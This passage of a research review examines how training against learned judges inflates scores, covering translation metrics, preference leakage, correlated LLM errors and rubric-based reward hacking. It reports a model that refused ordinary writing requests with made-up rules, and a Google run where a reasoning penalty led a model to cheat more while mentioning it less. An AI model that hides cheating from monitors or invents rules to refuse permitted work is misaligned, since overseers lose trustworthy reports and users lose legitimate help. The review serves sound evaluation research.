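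A second rating of the English–Serbian translations supports this. The official annotations contained obvious mistakes, such as correct passages marked as errors, so a translation researcher re-rated 40 documents for nine of the entries, including the human translation. Gemini was still clearly ahead, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, GPT-4.1 and the human translation were close to one another. The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which made up about 3.5% of the words for both Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT and about 1% or less for several other systems. Training on XCOMET had evidently not made Shy-hunyuan-MT translate word for word, at least in Serbian.

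These results show that the system was good, but not how much reinforcement learning improved it. Measuring that would require human ratings of the same model before reinforcement learning, and WMT's raters did not score that version. Part of the quality may come from the Hunyuan base model or from ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with Gemini does not measure the gain either, because AutoRank could have underrated Gemini for unrelated reasons.

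Judges that are weak in a language can misrank systems whether or not anyone has trained on their scores. For Icelandic, AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini and GPT-4.1 within one point of each other, while their human scores were 63.2, 77.6 and 68.0. Command A, which was not optimized for Icelandic, gave the human translation a score 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 gave it, although raters ranked that translation first. Cohere later found that such judges also make poor rewards.

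### Egyptian Arabic

The largest reversal came in Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 out of 100 with human raters and Gemini scored 60.6. Applying AutoRank's scaling to the preliminary scores shows how Shy-hunyuan-MT came out ahead:

| Metric | Shy, raw | Gemini, raw | Shy, scaled | Gemini, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
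| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Both language-model judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, which put it ahead overall. Weighting the three groups equally would have increased its lead, since two of the groups consist of trained metrics.

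The main fault was probably dialect. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian. CometKiwi's input does not specify the target language, let alone the dialect, and it tended to give higher scores to the systems that human raters scored lower. It gave less than 0.58 to all six machine systems that raters scored above 50, and more than 0.58 to all 12 that raters scored at 36 or below.

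This blindness hurt systems regardless of how their developers had trained them. AyaExpanse-8B and an online translation service, which the organizers added themselves, scored 2.0 and 1.7. The Arabic result therefore does not show that training on XCOMET lowered the score by 57 points. But rewarding a model with such a metric does not train it to produce Egyptian, and evaluating it with a related metric will not reveal that failure.

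### One model before and after tuning

Cohere's 2025 entry comes closer to a measurement of the true gain. Cohere built CommandA-WMT from Command A with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step, and the organizers entered the original Command A separately. Raters scored both in eight language pairs. These are six of them:

| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, original | Human score, tuned |
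|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs, and human scores also rose in most of them, though only slightly in Korean and Maasai. In Czech–German, the human score fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The size of the AutoRank improvement also poorly predicted the size of the human one. AutoRank improved slightly more in Italian than in Czech, but the human score rose by 2.3 points in Italian and 6.2 in Czech.

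In Egyptian Arabic, the tuned system lost more than half of its human score, probably because it had shifted towards standard Arabic. Its scores rose on all three trained metrics. The score from Command A, the model Cohere had built the system from, also rose, from 75.8 to 77.8. Among the automatic evaluators, only GPT-4.1 gave it a lower score, down from 80.0 to 75.4.

Unlike a ranking of unrelated systems, this comparison is between two versions of one model on the same test. It still cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Cohere changed several things at once and the organizers ran the original model with a generic prompt.

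Direct Quality Optimization (DQO), a DPO variant that learns from a quality estimation model, is a cleaner example of a gain that people confirmed. According to the abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, tuning a multilingual model on only some of its languages improved all of them, and both automatic metrics and human evaluation confirmed the improvements.

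DQO addresses a mismatch between the data a translation model learns from and the task its users want done. Ordinary training teaches the model to imitate the translations in its data, including mediocre ones. If the model can already produce better translations, training on even an imperfect judge's scores can help by making them more probable. The human evaluation shows that the gain was not entirely an artefact of the judge, though the metrics may still have overstated its size.

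### New rules and a new reversal in 2026

WMT (2026) still let developers train on metrics, but it dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and promised human ratings for nearly every system. It might leave out the weakest unconstrained entries if there were too many. To make this affordable, WMT planned to sample weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on, so that raters would spend most of their time on the stronger ones.

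Because there was no preliminary ranking to overturn, the closest parallel to the 2025 reversal is the result for PseudoRef, a system described in *In the Blind*. For each document, PseudoRef chose one of seven models' translations, mainly by MetricX-24 score. Human raters' scores placed it 13th of 44 systems when averaged over segments, and 20th when averaged within each document first.

The weak point was the choice of model. Where PseudoRef had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it came within about two points of the six strongest participating systems. Where it had kept one by an open model, it fell 14 to 17 points behind all six. The documents were equally hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second. MetricX had misjudged two specialized translation models in particular:

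| Model | Average MetricX error (lower is better) | Human score when selected |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

Google trained TranslateGemma by reinforcement learning with rewards that included MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric related to MetricX-24. Errors shared by the two metrics would explain why MetricX rated TranslateGemma best of the seven models even though TranslateGemma's selected translations scored about 25 points below those of GPT-5.5.

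Another plausible explanation is that MetricX doesn't take into account the instructions or video that human raters used. WMT26 gave instructions with each document and counted failure to follow them as an error. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran on their own fixed templates, while the general models received WMT's prompt. Raters also judged spoken material against the original video, and the open models' deficit was largest there, at 23.5 to 25.5 points. MetricX could therefore have overrated these models even if nobody had trained them on a metric. Human ratings of TranslateGemma and the untuned Gemma model on the same template would help separate the two causes.

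Other entries did well despite using learned judges. UvA-MT was among the six strongest systems in that comparison, and Wu and colleagues had used language models to compare its candidates in pairs.

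## Shared errors among language-model judges in alignment training

Alignment training teaches a language model to be helpful and avoid harm. It now relies on other language models much as translation training relies on metrics. These models can write answers for a new model to imitate, pick the better of two answers for preference tuning, or grade answers during reinforcement learning. Developers then often use a related language model to score the trained model. Human ratings of the trained models are scarce, so most of the evidence about shared errors comes from comparing judges with one another or with answer keys.

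### Answers, labels and rubrics

Suppose a teacher model ends every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, whether or not the question calls for it. A student model trained on these answers learns to do the same. If a judge from the same model family as the teacher treats such advice as a sign of safety, the student's safety score rises even though its answers are no safer.

The teacher can pass the same habit to the student without writing anything. It can favour the answer that mentions a doctor when labelling preference pairs, and it decides whether a stock sentence is enough to meet a rubric criterion such as "explains when to seek care".

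*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a rubric judge's score into true quality, noise, and the judge's biases, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the part of the score due to bias instead of true quality. Any of these biases that the evaluating judge also has are part of the shared error *S* in the two-judge model.

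### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the first route, in which one model writes training answers and a related model judges the student. They define preference leakage as an inflated score that results from this relation. If *y* is the student's output, *J* a judge related to the data generator and *J*′ an equally capable judge that is not, leakage means that

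E[*J*(*y*)] > E[*J*′(*y*)].

The generator and the judge can be related in three ways. They may be the same model. One may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Or they may belong to the same model family, as two versions of GPT do, and so share a design and much of their pretraining data.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each model wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They chose student versions without chat training because chat-trained versions might already have learned from other models' answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

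Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of generator *i*, and let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the average of *W*(*i*, *i*) and *W*(*i*, *j*). The preference leakage score for two generators is

½ [ (*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*, *j*)) / *A*(*i*, *j*) + (*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*, *i*)) / *A*(*j*, *i*) ].

If GPT-4o awards its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student and Gemini awards it only 40%, each student's win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than its average across the two judges, so the score is 20%. The same gap between judges produces a higher score when one student wins most of the comparisons. If the two judges gave GPT-4o's student 90% and 70%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the score would be 31%.

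| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All four large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither seems biased compared with the other, or Gemini may be the only judge that favours its student. The leakage score only measures disagreement between judges, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or detect an error common to all three.

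### How much leaks by each route

Li and colleagues varied the relation and the training method, using Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini data:

| Relation between generator and judge | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on answers | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | Fine-tuning on answers | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | Fine-tuning on answers | 22.3% |
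| Same family, same series | Fine-tuning on answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | Fine-tuning on answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | Preference labels (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Same model | Four examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

In the inheritance tests, a first student learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second student. Most of the judge's preference remained after this extra step, so a developer's model can inherit a judge's habits from a dataset that the judge did not write. The score for older series may be low because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had different preferences from their successors, or because they were weaker and their noisier verdicts pulled win rates towards 50%.

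The preference-label result is the most relevant to self-confirming improvement because the related model acts as a training judge in that experiment. Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two responses to each prompt. Leakage was less than a quarter of what it was when students trained on answers written by the teacher model. Li and colleagues suggest that pairwise training leads to less memorization. A label also conveys much less than a written answer, which contains the teacher's phrasing and layout. However, the experiment used a single round of tuning on fixed pairs, whereas reinforcement learning queries the judge repeatedly as the outputs change.

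Leakage rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It was highest for the smallest students and on subjective questions, and lowest on mathematics. Much of it came from the style and format of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the format had nearly the same effect. The judges did no better than chance when asked to recognize their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognizes a text is therefore a poor test for leakage.

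In one comparison with human preferences, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred that model's. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt did not help, but a correction fitted on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. They did not test an unrelated judge this way, so some of the bias may be a preference that most language models share.

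The effect on a public leaderboard looks modest. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few for a general estimate.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions have known answers, so researchers can measure shared errors on them without asking people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Excluding questions that both models get right keeps two models from seeming similar just because both are accurate.

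Records from two leaderboards show that language models often make the same errors. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason for the shared errors, a judge that picks a wrong option will overrate other models that pick it too.

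On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. As models improve, choosing a judge from another company may therefore protect less against shared errors. Models from different companies can also be connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link.

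In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated the differences, which is the check that the two-judge model suggests. The estimated correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Errors in the human ratings may account for some of this correlation, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings puts any error in it into both differences.

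Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge that marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. The judge's error in measuring a model's accuracy is

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right).

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a model is right on 60%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The judge then wrongly accepts 9% of the model's answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so the model's reported accuracy is 64%. If the developer trains the model on the judge's answers, and the only change is that they choose the same wrong answer in 80% of the cases where both are wrong, reported accuracy rises to 67% while true accuracy stays at 60%.

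On HELM, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge cannot credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. This kind of judge can therefore exaggerate a model's early progress and hide its later progress, once the model overtakes the judge.

Shashwat Goel and others proposed a finer measure of similarity in 2025, which also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. It has the form

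*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities, and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. If two models each assign an average probability of 0.7 to the correct one of four options, *c*ₑ is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a *κ* of 0.25. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and others also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

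### Hard questions or self-preference?

Many studies have found that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of this effect comes from the difficulty of the questions. A model usually gives a wrong answer because the question is hard for it, so it also struggles to judge answers to that question and may choose its own more or less by chance.

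To test this, they took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. Here are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
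|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain tasks and judges, including several larger Qwen models. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse, so any errors in their verdicts also affect the control.

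This is a strong objection to calling judges narcissistic, but a weaker one to the idea that they share errors. Training can still exploit a judge that accepts wrong answers to hard questions from any model. If the same questions are hard for the evaluating judge, it will accept the same answers. The control subtracts this general leniency because it is not self-preference, yet in the two-judge model it can be part of *S*. Roytburg and colleagues also tested only how judges rate their own answers, not how they rate models trained on their data or labels.

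### Does a shared family matter?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that judges often favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) kept judges from assessing their own outputs and found that answers got more support from judges in the author's family than from other judges. Much of the difference was related to familiarity. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though a significant part remained. Familiarity would also help to explain preference leakage, since a student trained on a teacher's answers learns to write text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

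In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight unlabelled answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, but one of the two was always the judge's own, so this could be ordinary self-preference.

Training a student model on one family's data does not always visibly affect how that family's judge scores it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two student models as dental hygiene coaches on answers written by Claude, then compared scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If Claude favoured students of Claude, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the students trained on more of the data. No measure showed this pattern for both students. The comparison started at 1,000 examples, so it would miss any favouritism that had fully developed by then.

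Some effects may also require a closer relation than belonging to the same family. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a judge can pass a trait to a student through its scores alone when the two are the same model. In eight cases where this worked, the average effect fell from 0.041 to −0.007 when an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family replaced the original, and to 0.012 when the replacement was a judge of that size from another family.

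Some comparisons are safe even with a related judge. *User as Code* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to judge seven memory systems that all wrote their answers with that same model. Regrading all 7,700 answers with Claude Opus 4.7 left the main rankings unchanged. Any bonus for Gemini's writing would have gone to all seven systems and largely cancelled out. The bias doesn't cancel this way in self-confirming improvement, because training gives the new system more of what the judge overrates than the old system had.

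### Rubric rewards under a second judge

Testing a model on new questions does not check for errors by the judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model's reward rose on held-out questions as well as on training questions, which is evidence against memorization. But the same judge scored both sets, and the paper acknowledges that it does not compare the judge's scores with those of people or other judges.

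A second judge is most informative when it scores the model both before and after training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained a Qwen model to act as a caregiver, with a larger Qwen model as the training judge. Its main evaluation used Claude Opus 4.7, and a further check compared the Qwen judge's scores for the final model with those of DeepSeek-V3.2. Close agreement would support the Qwen judge's scores for the final model, but it would not show how much of the improvement was real, because the two judges might have scored the starting model differently.

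In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing family effects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for medical consultations, using several judges in turn to grade its answers against rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then scored each trained model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations. The agreement column gives Cohen's *κ* for agreement with GPT-4.1 on individual criteria, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

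| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Training steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 7.22 |
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.235 | 200 | 13.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 200 | 14.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.415 | 200 | 17.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 | 140 | 17.20 |

Wang and colleagues call GPT-OSS-20B the cross-family judge because it is unrelated to the Qwen model being trained. But it belongs to the same family as the evaluating judge, so if family had a strong effect, the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B should have scored clearly higher than the one trained with Qwen3-30B. It scored slightly lower, though after fewer training steps. Another of their runs, apparently judged by Qwen3-30B but perhaps on less data, had reached only 15.34 after 140 steps. The model trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored almost 2 points higher than that, which could be due to either family or better judging.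 The experiment therefore gives no sign of a large family effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

The main result does not depend on evaluation by a Qwen judge. With Qwen3-30B as the training judge and 2,000 training conversations, the model's score from GPT-4.1 rose from 7.0 to 27.5. However, Wang and colleagues generated the training rubrics using other HealthBench rubrics as examples, so training and evaluation used similar standards for a good answer. The completeness score rose from 0.8 to 38.1, while communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained on rubrics, and judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

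A physician also checked GPT-OSS-120B's grading on 60 cases and agreed with 79.6% of its decisions on individual criteria. The answers in those cases came from Qwen3-30B, not from the trained model. The check supports the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training may have produced answers that the judge grades less accurately.

Even a lasting rise in a stronger judge's scores may not mean that a model's answers have improved. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against small Qwen judges and tracked their progress with GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained against judges that did not reason before scoring showed severe reward hacking. When the training judges did reason first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The models may have learned to write much better answers at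 that point, or they may have learned to produce something else that both judges score highly.

Yang and colleagues had clearer evidence because their two judges' scores moved in opposite directions. When both judges' scores rise, someone has to check whether the answers improved. None of these rubric experiments measures self-confirming improvement directly, because none has a related judge, an unrelated judge and humans all rate the same answers from before and after training.

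### A penalty on written reasoning

A similar failure can occur when a penalty and a safety measurement both depend on what a model writes about its own behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code written to pass a test without solving the problem. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

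Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

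As a rough illustration, suppose the model cheats 1,000 times at the start and 1,260 times at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The cases it mentions in its reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while the cases it doesn't mention would grow from 112 to about 459. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would record a 10% drop in cheating when cheating had risen by 26%.

This can happen without a pair of related judges. The penalty and the monitor both miss cheating that the model does not mention, and training pushes the model towards those cases. A monitor from another company would also miss it if it read the same text. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions.

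## Tests that reveal shared error without new human labels

Developers who have no human ratings of a trained system can still look for signs that its apparent gain is inflated. Five tests need only documentation, judge scores and automatic error counts.

### Tracing the lineage of the judges

The easiest test is for the developer to list every judge that influenced the system, including any that filtered data, chose checkpoints or reranked outputs, and every judge that scored the result. For each judge, the developer records its pretrained model, its human ratings, any synthetic training data and the model that wrote it, and the prompt or rubric. Anything that a training judge and an evaluating judge have in common is a possible source of shared error.

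For Shy-hunyuan-MT, this list would have linked the system's two rewards to all five AutoRank metrics. Even MetricX-24, which Google developed separately, was trained on WMT ratings, as XCOMET was.

The pretrained model belongs on the list even when the ratings differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt. The two groups rewarded systematically different values, and the difference persisted in new reward models trained on data of the same source and size. Prompts also matter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing judges from different families did not make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt. The list should also go back more than one step, because in Li and colleagues' inheritance tests, most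 of a judge's preference survived when one student model wrote the training data for another.

Companies often don't disclose this information, but some connections can be detected from the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the weights of two models to test whether they started from separate random initializations. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives developers a way to test whether another model, or a piece of text, derives from their own model. The developer must know the order of at least some of the original training data, and the test needs either a large amount of text or the retraining of several models.

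The weight test counts two judges as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they learned from exactly the same ratings, which is the most common connection in translation. A connection also does not prove that two judges share a particular error. For example, COMET-22 and CometKiwi did not make XCOMET's mistake about the Chinese shop order.

### Crossing the judges

A developer can measure how much each judge favours its own choices by optimizing the same starting system twice, once with each of two judges, and scoring both results with both judges. A judge's contrast is its score for the system it optimized minus its score for the system the other judge optimized. Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese experiment, with 20 candidates per sentence, provides all the necessary figures as changes relative to greedy decoding.

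| Evaluating judge | Change under COMET selection | Change under BLEURT selection | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +1.16 | −0.16 | 1.32 |
| BLEURT | −0.34 | +1.44 | 1.78 |

The two judges use different scales, so the larger contrast does not mean that BLEURT is easier to exploit. But both contrasts are positive, meaning that each judge gives the higher score to the translations it selected, so at least one judge ranks the two sets in the wrong order. The test doesn't identify which one, and part of a contrast may reflect a real aspect of quality that only one judge measures.

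A single positive contrast is weaker evidence. In the English–German filtering experiment, CometKiwi scored the model trained on its own selection 2.48 points above the one trained on MetricX's selection. But MetricX also gave the model trained on CometKiwi's selection the better error score, 4.90 compared with 5.22, so CometKiwi may have selected better data.

The two-judge model shows what crossing misses. Suppose the judges' private errors have the same variance, *u*². When a judge selects the outputs, its own score rises by *k*(*q*² + *s*² + *u*²)/sd(*T*). When the other judge selects them, it rises by *k*(*q*² + *s*²)/sd(*T*). The contrast is therefore

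*k* *u*² / sd(*T*),

which contains neither true quality nor shared error. With the variances used earlier and 20 candidates, the contrast is 2.64 − 1.98, or 0.66, although the judge overstates the gain from its own selection by twice that amount. If the judges had no private errors, the contrast would be zero no matter how large their shared error was.

In English–German translation, selecting with COMET raised BLEURT by 0.99, and selecting with BLEURT raised COMET by 0.30. The contrasts are again positive, at 1.01 for COMET and 1.40 for BLEURT, so each judge has preferences of its own. The gains on the other judge could come from better translations or from shared error. The near-zero leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama is ambiguous for the same reason, since it also comes from a crossed design.

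### Comparing score changes item by item

Averages can hide how two judges' scores move on individual sentences. This test needs two pairs of systems. The optimized pair is the system before and after optimization. The reference pair consists of two systems that differ for a reason unrelated to any judge, such as model size. For each sentence, the developer calculates the change in each judge's score, then fits a line to each pair:

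Δ*A* = *a* + *b* Δ*B*.

*A* is the training judge or a related judge, and *B* is a judge as different from *A* as possible. If *a* is near zero for the reference pair and clearly positive for the optimized pair, optimization has raised *A*'s scores even on sentences where *B*'s scores did not change.

Pombal and colleagues compared COMET (*A*) with chrF (*B*). After COMET selection, the intercept was almost 2 COMET points, which is how much COMET rose on sentences where chrF did not change.

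However, the result depends on the reference pair. A least-squares line passes through the average changes, so *a* equals the average of Δ*A* minus *b* times the average of Δ*B*. The two sizes of Tower in the reference pair differed by only 0.10 points on COMET and 0.43 on chrF. In the optimized pair, COMET rose by 1.16 and chrF fell by 3.48. With an assumed slope of 0.2 for both pairs, the intercepts are 0.01 and 1.86. Much of the difference between the intercepts was therefore already visible in the averages.

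A real improvement can also produce a positive intercept, because noise in *B* flattens the line. If better translations raise both judges' scores by 1 point on average and the slope is 0.5, the intercept is 0.5 even without bias. The reference pair should therefore contain a real improvement about as large as the one the developer hopes to confirm.

A developer can also read the individual sentences where *A* rose most while *B* fell. If many of them contain wrong names or missing clauses, the developer can count those errors across the whole test set.

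Shared error raises both judges' scores, so the points stay close to the usual line and the test misses the error. Kim and colleagues found the gap between XCOMET and a related reference-free metric nearly useless for spotting replaced names. In *REBEAL*, the gap worked much better for spotting references that contained copied source text or a sentence from elsewhere in the document.

### Raising the optimization pressure

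A developer can also use the training judge and at least one other judge to score a series of training checkpoints, or candidates selected from larger and larger pools. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the other's falls, as in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training judge's gain is probably inflated.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this divergence on school mathematics problems with known answers. It trained small Qwen models against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Over 150 steps, the share of held-out answers from the smaller model that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint. When the reward was based on correct answers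 instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with this reward.

The series has to be long enough. Wang tracked the fraction

*h* = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀),

where *f* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *f*₀ is that share at the start. For the smaller model, *h* reached 0.3 after about 14 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge but only after about 49 steps with a 7-billion-parameter one. A check at step 20 would have shown much less of the problem with the stronger judge.

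Sampling can also exaggerate a model's improvement. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy had risen by 13 points with sampling, but by only 0.4 points with greedy decoding. Training had mostly made the model more likely to sample answers it already favoured. Developers should test every checkpoint with greedy decoding as well as sampling.

In MBR decoding, a larger candidate pool can improve the choice as well as increase the pressure on the metric, because the extra candidates also serve as references. When Pombal and colleagues went from 20 to 50 candidates, the COMET gain from selecting with COMET grew from 1.16 to 1.50, but the fall in BLEURT almost disappeared.

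Sometimes the judges do not diverge because training has fooled all of them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Other judges, which had played no part in training, then scored the wrong answers:

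| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

A developer who monitored training with Gemma would have seen its scores rise along with the training judge's. But Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct ones that it rejects, the pass rate exceeds accuracy by

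(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

The excess cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the excess after training was only 0.086, compared with 0.735 in the main experiment.

The rising GPT-OSS-120B scores in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* were also misleading. In the 100 or so outputs the researchers read from one model, it consistently refused ordinary writing requests and justified the refusals with rules it had made up. This fault was obvious to a human reader, but a second judge with new questions and a different prompt did not reveal it. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 still preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

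### Planting and counting suspected errors

Tests that compare judges with one another can miss an error that all of the judges share. Planted errors avoid this problem because the developer knows where they are. The developer damages correct translations in one specific way, for instance by changing a number, and measures how much each judge's score falls. The developer then counts the same kind of error in the system's output before and after training. If the errors have become more common and both judges penalize them too lightly, the apparent gain is inflated.

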